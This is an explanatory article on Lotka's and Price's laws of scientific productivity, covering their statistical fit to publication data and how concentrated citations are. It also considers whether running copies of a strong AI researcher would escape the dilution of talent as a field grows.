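# Lotka's law, Price's law and whether copies of one strong AI researcher escape the dilution of talent

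## What do Lotka's and Price's laws say?

Lotka's law and Price's law are two rules about how unequally scientists publish. Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and statistician, reported in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926) that most authors write a single paper, and that the number of authors falls steeply and regularly as the number of papers per author rises. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, first took up the subject in his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). According to Price's law, about the square root of the number of authors in a field write half of its papers, so in a field of 10,000 authors, about 100 would write half of the papers.

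Both rules matter to anyone who pays for research. If most of a field's progress comes from a few people, the benefit of a larger workforce depends largely on how many of the new researchers are first-rate. A government that doubles its number of physicists may get twice as many first-rate ones. Or it may already employ nearly everyone with great talent for physics, in which case the newcomers will mostly be weaker than the people they join. This second outcome is called dilution, a fall in the average ability of researchers, or in the average quality of their work, as a field expands.

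A company that owns a strong AI researcher can run as many copies of it as its hardware allows, whereas a ministry or university cannot copy its best physicist. If dilution happens because the best people run out, copying the best researcher looks like a way around it.

Inequality in scientific output is easy to find. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, an essay on whether a small elite does most of science, cites a count by John Ioannidis and colleagues of the 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Only about 1% of them, roughly 150,000 people, published every year, but they accounted for 40% of all the papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

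### Heavy tails and power laws

In the chemical index that Lotka used, the average author had 3.3 entries over ten years, while the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346, or one every ten or eleven days. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large values like his make up much of the total. Most human measurements, such as height, are not heavy-tailed. The tallest of 1,000 adults is perhaps a fifth taller than average, and removing that person reduces the group's total height by about a tenth of one percent.

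A power law is one formula that produces a heavy tail. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, take their definition from the physicist Mark Newman: a quantity follows a power law when the probability of a given value varies inversely as some power of that value. Applied to authors, this gives Lotka's law in its general form:

number of authors with n papers = C / n^α

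Here C is a constant that depends on the size of the field, and α is the Lotka exponent. A larger α means less inequality in the number of papers per author. Suppose 100 authors in a small field have one paper each. If α is 2, 25 authors have two papers, about 11 have three, about 6 have four, and one has ten. If α is 3, only 12 or 13 have two papers and about 4 have three, and it would take ten such fields to find one author with exactly ten.

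The share of authors with at least n papers is often more useful than the share with exactly n. Adding up 1/n² for every value from n upward gives a sum close to 1/n, and in general the addition takes one off the exponent. The share with at least n papers therefore falls roughly as 1/n^a, where a = α − 1 is called the tail index. Doubling n halves the number of authors who reach it if the tail index is 1, and leaves a quarter of them if it is 2. The exponent and the tail index are easy to confuse because different writers may use either one to describe the same field.

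### Lotka's count

Lotka wanted to know what part people "of different calibre" play in the progress of science, and he began with how much they published. Using the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all the current work in chemistry, he counted how many names had one entry, how many had two, and so on. He covered only the letters A (1,543 authors) and B (5,348), for a total of 6,891 people. He left out companies, because a firm's name stands for an unknown number of researchers, and credited each joint paper only to its senior author.

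Lotka recognized that the number of publications is a poor measure of their value, so he repeated the count using Felix Auerbach's *Geschichtstafeln der Physik* (1910), a 110-page book of tables listing the outstanding contributions to physics from its beginnings to 1900. Its index held 1,325 names. An entry meant that a historian had judged the work important, so the second count partly reflected quality as well as quantity.

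When Lotka plotted both sets of figures on logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, the points lay close to straight lines. A straight line on such a plot is the signature of a power law, and its slope gives the exponent. He got 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists, after setting aside the most prolific authors in each source, a choice that later statisticians have criticised. He wrote the relation as

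x^n · y = constant

where x is the number of contributions, y is the proportion of people who made that many, and n is the exponent now usually written α.

With α equal to 2, Lotka could work out the constant C exactly. The shares of authors with one paper, two papers, three papers and so on must add up to 1, so C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 1. The series adds up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so C is 6/π², or about 0.608. Of every 1,000 authors, about 608 have one paper, 152 have two, 68 have three and 38 have four.

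People often misstate these figures. Bensman and Smolinsky, for example, give 600, 250, 111 and 63 for the same four groups. The last three numbers are a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth of all 1,000 authors, but Lotka's fractions apply to the number of authors with one paper. The four numbers add up to 1,024 people, even without counting anyone with five or more papers.

The table sets Lotka's two counts beside the inverse-square law, each scaled to 1,000 authors and rounded.

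| Papers or contributions | Chemists, 1907–1916 | Physicists, to 1900 | Law with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 579 | 592 | 608 |
| 2 | 154 | 154 | 152 |
| 3 | 72 | 96 | 68 |
| 4 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 to 10 | 93 | 85 | 77 |
| More than 10 | 61 | 36 | 58 |

Lotka found the similarity between the two sources "somewhat remarkable". One is a near-complete list of ten years of routine chemistry and the other is a selection of the best physics of all time, yet a little under 60% of the people in each appear exactly once. Curves of this shape occur in many unrelated subjects, including incomes, and Lotka warned that the shape alone reveals little or nothing about its cause.

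The last row of the table covers the 419 chemists with more than ten entries, who were 6% of the authors and had 43% of all the entries. This concentration follows from the formula. If 1,000 authors follow the law with α = 2, about 608 write one paper, 220 write two or three, 92 write four to seven, and 42 write eight to fifteen. These bands produce about 608, 507, 462 and 441 papers respectively. Each band has fewer than half as many members as the one before it but writes nearly as many papers. Beyond fifteen papers, each further band adds a little over 400 papers, so the field's total output depends on how many papers the most productive person writes. That is why people who plan research focus so much on the most productive authors.

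### Price's law

Lotka described the whole range of authors, from the majority who wrote one paper to Abderhalden. Price wanted a quick way to state the size of the productive core. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) says that about half of the published literature comes from about the square root of the total number of journals or authors. If a country has 1,000,000 publishing scientists, 1,000 of them write half of its papers. If the world has 30,000 journals, about 175 of them carry half of its literature. In *Price and Rousseau* (2002), Ronald Rousseau, a mathematician who studies publication counts, gives the version now standard, that among N sources, the top √N have 50% of the items.

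Price compared the distribution to that of millionaires and peasants in a highly capitalistic economy. He did not insist on one formula, and he thought the several candidates, including the inverse square, approximated one another well enough over the ranges studied so far. As evidence he cited two manuscripts then in private circulation, one by Donald Beaver on journals and one by John Britton on the productivity of scientists.

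He also thought that the 1,000 scientists who write half of the literature would probably account for 70–80% of its important content, because productive authors tend to write the more important papers. He conceded that the link is far from perfect, but any such link would raise their share of the important content above half. This argument supports the direction of the effect but not its size, so the 70–80% is best read as an informed guess.

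Price also said that, beyond the core, the number of people has to double to capture each further ten percent or so of the literature. This cannot hold for fields of every size. It works for a field of about 1,000 authors, where the core is 32 people and five doublings include everybody. In his own example of a million scientists, the core is 1,000 people, so five doublings would account for all the literature with only 32,000 authors and leave none for the other 968,000. A gain of about five percent per doubling would fit a field that large better.

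Outside the core, most authors with only one or two papers never publish again, which Price called the "infant mortality" of science. He estimated that a field growing by 7% a year may gain 17% in new authors while losing 10% of its old ones. N in Price's law therefore depends on the period covered. Over a few months, nearly every author has one paper and there is hardly any core. Over decades, the core becomes distinct, but N also includes many people who left long ago.

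Price also offered a psychological explanation of the pattern. He suggested that going from a first paper to a second is about as difficult as going from the 10th to the 20th or from the 100th to the 200th. Lotka's law with α = 2 behaves in roughly this way. Of 1,000 authors, about 64 reach ten papers and 31 reach twenty, and each further doubling loses about half of those who remain.

### Three claims about square roots

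Price's law describes who writes the papers in a field of a given size. Writers often conflate it with two other claims that also involve a square root, but the three are about different things, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The eminence claim, which also goes back to Price's 1963 book, is that the number of eminent scientists grows as the square root of the number of scientists. The New York Review of Books reported this as one of his main points, along with the claim that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists. Together, these imply that to double its eminent scientists, a country needs four times as many scientists and must spend sixteen times as much on research. According to Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, sociologists had assumed that science advances at a rate set by the number of talented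 people who enter it. Price challenged this by arguing that the supply of high-quality scientists grows more slowly than the total number of scientists.

Dilution follows from the eminence claim. If 100 of 10,000 scientists are eminent and the field grows to 1,000,000, the claim implies that only 1,000 will be eminent, so their share drops from 1% to 0.1%.

Price's law picks out the top √N authors, which means 100 people in a field of 10,000 and 1,000 in a field of 1,000,000. The size of this group is fixed by definition, so it doesn't prove that the number of eminent people grows only as the square root of a field's size. If both fields follow Lotka's law with α = 2, an author needs about 61 papers to be in the top 100 of the smaller field and about 608 to be in the top 1,000 of the larger one. About 10,000 people in the larger field have at least 61 papers, a hundred times as many as in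 the smaller field, and the larger field is also a hundred times the size. A field can therefore be extremely unequal at every moment and still produce eminent people in proportion to its size, provided that the standard for eminence stays the same.

The important-output claim is that the number of important results grows as the square root of the number of all results. If 10,000 papers contain 100 important ones, then 1,000,000 papers contain 1,000. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave the claim its best-known wording in 1978. The claim is about results rather than people, whereas Price's guess about the 70–80% is about how important work divides among authors. Price's guess implies nothing about how much more important work a larger literature would contain.

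The name "Rousseau's law" has helped to blur these claims. *Rousseau's law* (Furner, 2002), a query to a mailing list for researchers who study publication counts, quotes Rescher tracing both the eminence claim and the important-output claim to the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Ronald Rousseau replied the next day that "Rousseau's law" is another name for Price's law. The attribution to the philosopher is also shaky. Ronald Rousseau says the philosopher stated the rule explicitly in *The Social Contract*, about the size of a governing elite, but the linguist George Zipf, whom Furner also quotes, could find only the general sense and no specific passage.

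The eminence claim is about a shortage of exceptional people, which a laboratory would not have if it could copy an exceptional researcher. But the important-output claim would apply to any results, including those produced by copies. If it is true, a hundred times as many results from copies of the best researcher would still include only ten times as many important ones.

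## How well do the two laws fit the counts of papers?

Lotka's law fits the counts well for the many authors with few papers but badly for the few authors with many. Price's law, which is about those few prolific authors, fails by a wide margin on both sets of counts that Lotka published in 1926, and it does no better on newer counts.

### Fitting a straight line

Taking logarithms turns Lotka's law into the equation of a straight line:

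log(number of authors with n papers) = log C − α · log n

Lotka found α by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. Bensman and Smolinsky repeated his calculation in a spreadsheet and got the same exponents to three decimal places. They also calculated R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, and got 0.99 and 0.98.

Lotka's fit looks better than it is because he left out the most productive scientists. He used only chemists with up to 30 entries and physicists with up to 17, because so few people had more that the counts became erratic. This excluded 71 chemists and 16 physicists, about 1% of each group, who had 16.65% of the chemistry entries and 13.27% of the physics entries. Any claim about a productive elite depends on these people. Bensman and Smolinsky report that Mark Newman advises against discarding the tail, because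 it often contains useful information and many quantities follow a power law only there.

Another problem is that least squares on the logarithms gives every point the same weight, so the 3,991 chemists with one entry affect the fit no more than the seven with 30. R² is a lenient test because many curves that are not power laws look nearly straight on logarithmic axes. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, also notes that the method doesn't force the fitted shares of authors to add up to 100%. For the chemists, they add up to about 103%. Lotka avoided this by keeping the slope of the line and calculating a new constant.

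The method still fails when the 71 chemists are put back. When Smolinsky ran least squares on the full data, the exponent fell from 1.89 to 1.81, as if very productive chemists were more common than Lotka had thought. The likely reason is that most of the high values of n have no authors. Zero has no logarithm, so these values disappear from the plot. The values that remain have one or two authors each, and no point can sit lower than one author, so the line flattens even though authors keep getting rarer as n rises.

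Statisticians now prefer maximum likelihood, which finds the value of α that makes the observed counts most probable. It gives every author the same weight and doesn't require leaving any out. Smolinsky applied it to all 6,891 chemists and got 1.97, so Lotka's round figure of 2 was a good estimate, although he reached it by a poor method.

### Too few very productive authors

An exponent near 2 does not make a power law the right curve. Smolinsky also tried a power law with an exponential cutoff, in which a second factor thins out the authors faster and faster as n rises:

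share of authors with n papers ∝ e^(−n/58) / n^1.815

The cutoff lowers the number of authors predicted by the power law alone by about a sixth at ten papers, nearly two thirds at 58 papers and 97% at 200 papers. The statistic comparing the two models was 117.8, and any value above 6.64 favours the cutoff at the 1% significance level. But Smolinsky warns that with thousands of authors, small differences in shape can produce large statistics.

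As a more direct check, the figures below compare the number of chemists at each level of output in Lotka's table with the number the inverse-square law gives for 6,891 authors.

| Entries, 1907–1916 | Chemists expected with α = 2 | Chemists found |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 30 | 261 | 348 |
| 31 to 100 | 96 | 67 |
| More than 100 | 42 | 4 |

The law predicts too few chemists with up to 30 entries and far too many with more than 100. Lotka made his cut almost exactly where the actual counts go from above the law's predictions to below them. He wrote in a footnote that there were "somewhat more persons of very great productivity" than the simple law predicts. Among the chemists, that is true only of those with 11 to 30 entries and of Abderhalden, who had three times as many entries as the next chemist. The table shows a lighter tail than the law predicts, although Bensman and Smolinsky read the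 footnote as an early insight into heavy tails. The physicists show the same shortage, since 16 of them made more than 17 contributions, where the law predicts 46.

The line also bends steadily rather than breaking at one point. Among the chemists, 1,061 had at least five entries, 484 had at least ten, 172 had at least twenty, 46 had at least forty and 7 had at least eighty. With a tail index of 1, each doubling of the minimum number of entries should leave about half of the authors. The first doubling does, but the next three leave 36%, 27% and 15%.

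Price (1976) says in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* that among the most productive authors in Lotka's data, and in many other examples, the number with at least n papers falls as 1/n² rather than 1/n, which means a Lotka exponent near 3 at the top. He thought an exponent of about 2.7 fitted the whole range best, and he checked it against the world record for papers by one author. In a population of a million authors, an exponent of 2.7 gives the most productive one about 3,400 papers, while an exponent of 2 gives about 600,000. The record at the time was 3,904, by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell.

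### Fits in other fields

Some early reports that Lotka's law held in other subjects came from errors of arithmetic. *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (Coile, 1978) re-examined two of them. In one, Larry Murphy had studied ten years of authors in *Technology and Culture*, a journal on the history of technology. He started from the 130 authors with one article and predicted a quarter as many with two, a ninth as many with three, and so on. This gave a total of 190 authors, but there were only 170.

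Lotka's formula predicts that about 61% of all authors have one paper, but Coile found that the share in Murphy's data was 76%. He then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which adds up the shares of authors from one paper upward, finds the largest gap between the observed and predicted running totals, and compares it with the largest gap that chance would plausibly produce. The gap in Murphy's data was 0.154 and the limit was 0.127. For the literature on map librarianship, the gap was 0.160 and the limit was 0.093. Coile concluded that Lotka's law did not apply to either field, but his test ruled out only an exponent of 2. A field in which 76% of authors have one paper could still follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.6.

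Miranda Pao, an information scientist, proposed a standard procedure in 1985 to stop researchers from assuming that α is 2. Askew followed it closely in *An Examination of Lotka's law in the Field of Library and Information Studies* (2008). She took authors from 28 library-science journals between 1996 and 2006 and, like Lotka, kept only surnames beginning with A or B. She found an exponent of 2.1, and Lotka's law passed the test of fit because the largest gap between the data and the law's predictions was 0.023, just under the limit of 0.027.

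Passing a test like Askew's is weak evidence that a law fits the most productive authors. The top 1% make up only 0.01 of the running total, so a law could be badly wrong about all of them and still pass. Smolinsky found that for Lotka's chemists the largest gap was at one paper per author, whichever curve he fitted. Even so, Ronald Rousseau, whom Smolinsky quotes, wrote in 2002 that most large datasets do not meet the usual statistical standards for a Lotka distribution.

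The large literature on artificial intelligence does fit Lotka's law, but with a higher exponent than Lotka's 2. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers 23,460 authors and reports an exponent of 2.84. The largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative shares of authors is 0.0073 with that exponent and 0.2018 with an exponent of 2. About 81% of the authors have one paper, whereas an exponent of 2 predicts 61%. *Scientometric Analysis of the German IR Community within TREC & CLEF* (2025) reports that a much smaller field, German research on information retrieval, comes close to Lotka's exponent, with the best match among authors with few publications.

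Most of the other published exponents are also above 2. Newman (2000), in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, measured two from papers dated 1995 to 1999, one for the biomedical database MEDLINE and one for a collection of computer science preprints. *The Genetic Programming Collaboration Network and its Communities* (2007) adds an exponent for genetic programming, a branch of computer science that evolves programs by trial and selection, and lists earlier results for mathematics and neuroscience.

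| Literature | Lotka exponent (α) |
|---|---|
| Chemistry, 1907–1916 (maximum likelihood) | 1.97 |
| Library and information science | 2.1 |
| Neuroscience | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | 2.4 |
| Genetic programming | 2.5 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.84 |
| Biomedicine | 2.86 |
| Computer science preprints | 3.41 |

A larger exponent means less inequality, so on these figures Lotka's chemists were unusually unequal. But part of the difference comes from how people collected the data. Nobody can build up a long list of papers in a sample that covers only five years. The computer science preprints came from only about 160 institutions, so a prolific author's other papers may be missing. The exponent also does not always describe the whole field. Newman found that the biomedical counts follow a power law closely, at least in the tail. If they followed it from one paper upward with an exponent of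 2.86, the average author would have about 1.5 papers, but the actual average was 6.4.

A plain power law fitted the counts of physics preprints poorly, so Newman had to add an exponential cutoff, as Smolinsky later did for Lotka's chemists. Newman attributed the cutoff to the five-year window. Lotka's chemists had ten years, and Abderhalden reached 346 entries, so time alone does not explain why so few others passed 100.

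The largest recent test, by Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, used the whole-career publication lists of 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship. The lists contained 2.4 million articles. A lognormal distribution fitted the counts much better than a power law did. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, so on Lotka's axes the points bend downward instead of following a straight line.

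To test the fit, Frota and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial samples from the lognormal curve. Nearly half fit the curve less closely than the real data did, as one would expect if the curve were right. The curve's median is 68 papers. About 18% of researchers reach twice that number, 3% four times and 0.3% eight times. Each doubling therefore excludes a larger share of the remaining researchers, as it did among Lotka's chemists.

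The sample, however, includes only established researchers. Each had at least ten articles, with at least ten years between the first and the last, and a committee had chosen them for the quality of their work. The sample therefore excludes people with one or two papers, who make up most of Lotka's data. The study is good evidence that output among established scientists is closer to lognormal than to a power law, but it doesn't show the distribution for everyone who has published a paper.

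### Who counts as an author

Lotka admitted that crediting joint papers only to the senior author inflated the highest totals, since Abderhalden's 346 entries were not the work of "one person unassisted". Most later studies give every author full credit for a joint paper. According to Askew, Pao complained that this makes their exponents hard to compare with Lotka's.

The choice of whom to credit can raise or lower the exponent. Suppose the head of a laboratory writes ten papers, each with a different student who never publishes again. If only the head gets credit, the data contain one author with ten papers. If everybody gets credit, the data also contain ten authors with one paper each, and the exponent rises. If only the first-named author gets credit and that is always the student, the head is missing from the data and nobody has more than one paper. The choice hardly mattered in Murphy's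 data. When Coile removed six co-authors, the share of authors with one article fell from 76.5% to 76.2%. But Murphy studied historians, who mostly write alone.

Large teams have the opposite effect to one-time students, because they add people with many papers. In the high-energy physics database that Newman studied, papers had nine authors on average and a few had hundreds. Neither a power law nor a power law with a cutoff fitted the counts, because there was a bulge of people with around 100 papers in five years. Newman attributes the bulge to a few big collaborations that each published about 100 papers and credited every member with all of them.

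Paper counts can also exaggerate the output of the most productive authors when several people share a name. The most prolific author in Newman's biomedical data was T. Suzuki, with 1,697 papers in five years, or nearly one a day. Newman thought that this was several people, and that the same was probably true of most of the other leading names, which were also common Japanese or Chinese ones. He suggested that the heavy tail in biomedicine might be an illusion. Frota and colleagues avoided this problem by using a national database in which Brazilian researchers enter their own publications. Of these studies, theirs has the cleanest records of who wrote what, and another distribution clearly fits its data better than the power law does. This may be partly because the study covers only established researchers.

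### Where Price's law comes from

Price's law follows from Lotka's law only when α is exactly 2 and there is no limit on how much one person can write.

Take a field of 10,000 authors. With α equal to 2, about 6,079 of them have one paper and 6,079/n² have n papers. Multiplying by n gives the number of papers that each group writes, 6,079/n. The field's total is therefore

6,079 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

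where M is the output of the most productive author. This sum never settles down to a final value. It keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of M, so the total depends on where it stops. A reasonable place is the level that only one author in the field would be expected to reach, which is about 6,079 papers. The sum is then 9.29 and the field has about 56,500 papers.

Half of 9.29 is 4.645, and the sum reaches that figure at n = 58. Authors with up to 58 papers therefore write half of the literature, and about 103 people with 59 or more papers write the rest. Price's law predicts 100 people, the square root of 10,000.

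The square root appears because half the logarithm of a number is the logarithm of its square root. Authors with more than roughly √M papers each wrote half of the papers. There are also roughly √M such authors, and M grows in proportion to the size of the field. For a field of a million authors, the same calculation gives a core of about 1,040.

Price published a version of this argument in 1976 and said that he had not seen the mathematical basis of his law when he first stated it. He used 1/(n(n + 1)), a formula very close to the inverse square that he had derived from a model in which success breeds success. Under that formula, the top r authors write about N × log r papers in total. The whole field of N authors writes about N × log N papers, so the top √N authors write about half of them.

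The most productive author would have to write implausibly many papers. Writing 6,000 papers in a forty-year career means finishing about three a week. In the field of a million authors, the top author would need about 608,000 papers, or 42 a day. Price's law holds only if such people exist, because they and a few others with nearly as many papers supply so much of the total.

Now suppose that nobody can write more than 100 papers. The sum then stops at 1/100, where it is 5.19, and it reaches about half of that at n = 7. Authors with eight or more papers therefore write about half of the literature, and a field of 10,000 authors has about 750 of them. The limit of 100 papers does not depend on the size of the field, so the halfway point stays the same and this core of authors grows in proportion to N. In a field of a million, the core is about 75,000 people, while Price's law gives only 1,000.

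An exponent above 2 has the same effect, even with no limit on output. If papers came in continuous amounts rather than whole numbers, the share of authors with at least n papers would be 1/n^(α−1), and those authors would write a share of 1/n^(α−2) of all the papers. Setting the second expression equal to one half and solving for n gives

share of authors who write half the papers = (1/2)^((α−1)/(α−2))

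The formula gives 25% for α = 3 and 12.5% for α = 2.5. Counting in whole papers raises these figures, to about 32% for α = 3, because so many authors have exactly one paper. N does not appear in the formula, so once a field is large, its core is a fixed share of its authors. If α is below 2 and an author's output has no limit, the most productive few write so many of the papers that the core eventually stops growing, however many authors join.

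The square root therefore holds for only one value of α. Exponents on one side of it give a core proportional to the field, while those on the other side give a core of constant size. Price recognized that real fields did not quite match this value but thought they came close. But even a modest change in α greatly changes the size of the core. For an exponent of 2.7, which Price preferred, the formula gives a core of about 19% of authors. In a field of a million, that is about 186,000 people, nearly two hundred times the 1,000 given by his law. Price also co-wrote a 1976 note with the sociologist Paul Allison and three others on the problems of interpreting and applying Lotka's law.

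### Price's law against real counts

Lotka's table is detailed enough to test Price's law without fitting a curve. It covers 6,891 chemists, and the square root of 6,891 is 83, so the law predicts that the top 83 chemists had half of the chemistry entries. These are the 71 people with more than 30 entries, the seven with 30 and five of those with 29. Together they had 18% of the entries, and Abderhalden alone had 1.5%. The top 604 chemists, or 8.8% of the total, had half.

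Price's law predicts that about 36 of the 1,325 physicists in Auerbach's tables, the square root of the total, made half the contributions. The top 36 made 22%, and it took the top 179 to reach half. A historian chose what to list by importance, so the law's failure is not confined to routine papers.

Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"*, stated Price's law exactly in terms of probability and worked out a distribution that obeys it. They found no evidence that this distribution describes how many papers people publish. Paul Nicholls tested the law in 1988, examined its relation to Lotka's law, and also found that it did not hold.

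The curves fitted to two of the newer datasets give rough estimates of the share of authors who wrote half of the papers. For the artificial intelligence literature, an exponent of 2.84 implies about a quarter. For the Brazilian researchers, the lognormal curve of Frota and colleagues implies 23%. The table compares these estimates with the exact counts from Lotka's data.

| Group | Authors (N) | √N | Share of papers by the top √N | Authors needed for half |
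|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists, 1907–1916 | 6,891 | 83 | 18% | 604 (8.8%) |
| Physicists, to 1900 | 1,325 | 36 | 22% | 179 (13.5%) |
| Artificial intelligence (from fitted curve) | 23,460 | 153 | about 9% | about 6,000 (a quarter) |
| Brazilian fellows (from fitted curve) | 26,876 | 164 | about 4% | about 6,100 (23%) |

The last row exaggerates the failure. Adding all the Brazilian authors with only a few papers would greatly increase N but add relatively few papers, so the most productive people would be a smaller percentage of the whole. The estimate for artificial intelligence has a different weakness, because it assumes that the power law continues to the top.

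John Ioannidis and colleagues counted 15 million scientists, which allows a check of Price's law across science as a whole. The law predicts that about 3,900 of them wrote half of the papers. Nearly all of the most prolific authors must be among the 150,000 or so who published every year, since it is hard to write hundreds of papers while skipping years. If 3,900 of them had written half of the literature, the whole group would have accounted for at least about half, but it accounted for a little under 42%.

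For fields of any size, real output is less skewed than Price's law predicts. In all four groups in the table, the top √N authors wrote much less than half of the papers. Summaries of this research sometimes wrongly give the opposite reason for rejecting the law, that output is more skewed than it predicts.

Price's law can be right for very small groups. In a group of 25 authors, √N is five people, or 20% of the group, and Lotka's most productive 20% wrote well over half of the papers. If the core is always 8.8% of the authors, as it was among the chemists, it equals √N when there are about 130 authors. With the physicists' 13.5%, it equals √N at about 55 authors. Someone who tests Price's law on a department or a narrow specialty may therefore find more concentration than the law predicts. In larger fields the law predicts too much concentration, and the error grows with size. At 8.8%,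 a field of a million authors would have a core of about 88,000, but Price's law gives 1,000.

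## Is scientific impact as concentrated as publication?

Citations are more concentrated than papers, but the best-known figures exaggerate the difference because of how they count joint work. Paper counts ignore quality, as Lotka recognized, so most people who want to measure contribution count citations, which are references to a paper in later papers.

*Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) uses Google Scholar's public records to measure how citations are divided among scientists at leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge. About 10% of a university's scientists account for 65% of its citations, while the least-cited half account for only 3%. By comparison, the most productive 10% of Lotka's chemists had about 53% of the entries. Citations are just as uneven within single careers. For a group of world-leading scientists that included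 the physicist Richard Feynman, the top 10% of a person's articles had 71% of the citations on average, and the bottom half had less than 3%.

Citations are only a loose measure of influence. Physics Today's *The Nobel Prize in Physics* examined 176 prizewinning papers. Some collected hundreds of citations within a few years and others remain fairly obscure, but prizewinning work generally stays in use far longer than even the most-cited physics papers. *Science of science* (Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that an author's reputation markedly raises a paper's citations in its first years, after which the paper's impact depends on how other scientists receive it. Many studies count only the first five years of citations, so they measure some reputation along with merit.

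### The scientists who publish every year

The most striking evidence for a small elite still comes from *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014), which used Scopus, a large database of journal articles, to identify the 1% of scientists who published every year from 1996 to 2011. These scientists accounted for 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

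The median member of the core had 94 papers and 1,536 citations, while the median for everyone else was one paper and three citations. Authors who missed a single year of publishing had a median of only 712 citations. Part of that gap reflects how much people wrote. Among authors with fewer than 50 papers, those who never missed a year had no more citations than those who missed one.

The core is also less exclusive than "1% of scientists" suggests. About 58% of the 15 million authors published in only one year, and many of them were probably students or support staff. Only 8.2%, or about 1.2 million people, published in at least eight of the 16 years, and roughly one in eight of them belong to the core. The definition also excludes anyone who started after 1996 or stopped before 2011, however good their work.

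Co-authorship inflates the core's share much more. A paper counts towards the 41.7% if even one of its authors belongs to the core. Counting author places is fairer. Ioannidis and colleagues report an average of 122.7 papers for each core member and 4.9 for everyone else. Multiplying by the number of people in each group gives 18.5 million author places for the core and 73.5 million for the rest, so the core filled about 20% of the places. The same calculation for citations, with averages of 2,550 and 58, gives the core about 31%.

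| Measure | Share of the core (1% of authors) |
|---|---|
| Author places on papers | 20% |
| Citations, counted once for every author | 31% |
| Papers with at least one core author | 41.7% |
| Papers with over 1,000 citations and at least one core author | 87.1% |

The first two rows treat papers and citations the same way, and the core's share of citations is about one and a half times its share of papers. The 87% is harder to interpret because it depends on team size. If the core filled 20% of author places at random, the chance that a paper included a core member would be 20% with one author, 59% with four and 89% with ten. Teams do not form at random, but if the most-cited papers had large teams, most of those papers would include a core member even if the core had no special talent for writing important papers.

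Fractional counting avoids counting the same paper several times by dividing the credit equally among its authors, but it cannot identify who had the idea or did the work. If a professor supplied the laboratory and a student made the discovery, each gets half the credit. *What Is Wrong With the Current Evaluative Bibliometrics?* describes a study by Aksnes and Aagaard of an annual list of the most highly cited researchers. They found that these researchers usually do not owe their place on the list to an extraordinary individual contribution.

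### The growing share of the top 1%

The most-cited scientists' share of citations has grown. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, studied about 4 million authors and 26 million papers in the natural, medical and agricultural sciences. The top 1% of authors received 14% of the citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015.

*Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), which reviews this finding, notes that the top 1% did not become more productive by fractional counting and that their papers did not gain in average impact. Their names appeared on more papers, so the finding doesn't show that the best scientists were pulling away from everyone else. Suppose a scientist writes five papers a year, each with two co-authors. Fractional counting gives this person 5/3, or about 1.67, papers. If the same scientist later joins ten papers a year, each with five co-authors,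 the fractional count is 10/6, which is still about 1.67. A count that credits every author with the whole paper rises from five to ten, and the scientist's citations also double if each paper attracts as many as before.

Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reports that ordinary scientists also joined more and larger collaborations but published slightly less. Junior researchers often support projects led by others, so growth in large projects can raise the leader's publication count without raising theirs. Jens Peter Andersen told the magazine that citations are a poor measure of one scientist's contribution. He thought huge teams could have contributed to the rise, but said in Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* that more research was needed to establish the link.

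Comparing people of different ages makes the trend harder to interpret, because older scientists are much more likely to be in the top 1%. Sun, Caccioli and Livan (2023), in *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers*, compared only people who had started publishing in the same year. Their data covered 5.2 million authors in 57 disciplines, but they ranked only the fifth or so who published in both the first and second five years of their careers. Citations to early work became more evenly spread from the group that started in 1986 to the group that started in 2003, then less evenly spread in later groups.

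Inequality can therefore rise across science while it falls among newcomers. The two studies cover periods that only partly overlap, but their results fit together if most of the gains went to senior scientists who run large groups. Sun and colleagues also found that people near the top of their cohort after five years were especially likely to still be there after ten. We can't tell from rankings alone whether this stability reflects lasting ability or the lasting benefits of an early success.

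### Do leading scientists need ordinary ones?

Even if citations are very unequally distributed, leading scientists might still depend on thousands of ordinary researchers for measurements, methods and minor results. This idea is called the Ortega hypothesis, after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre". The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists.

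Ortega did not hold the view named after him. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, point out that he drew no line between elite and ordinary scientists. He thought all modern scientists were mediocre because they had to specialize.

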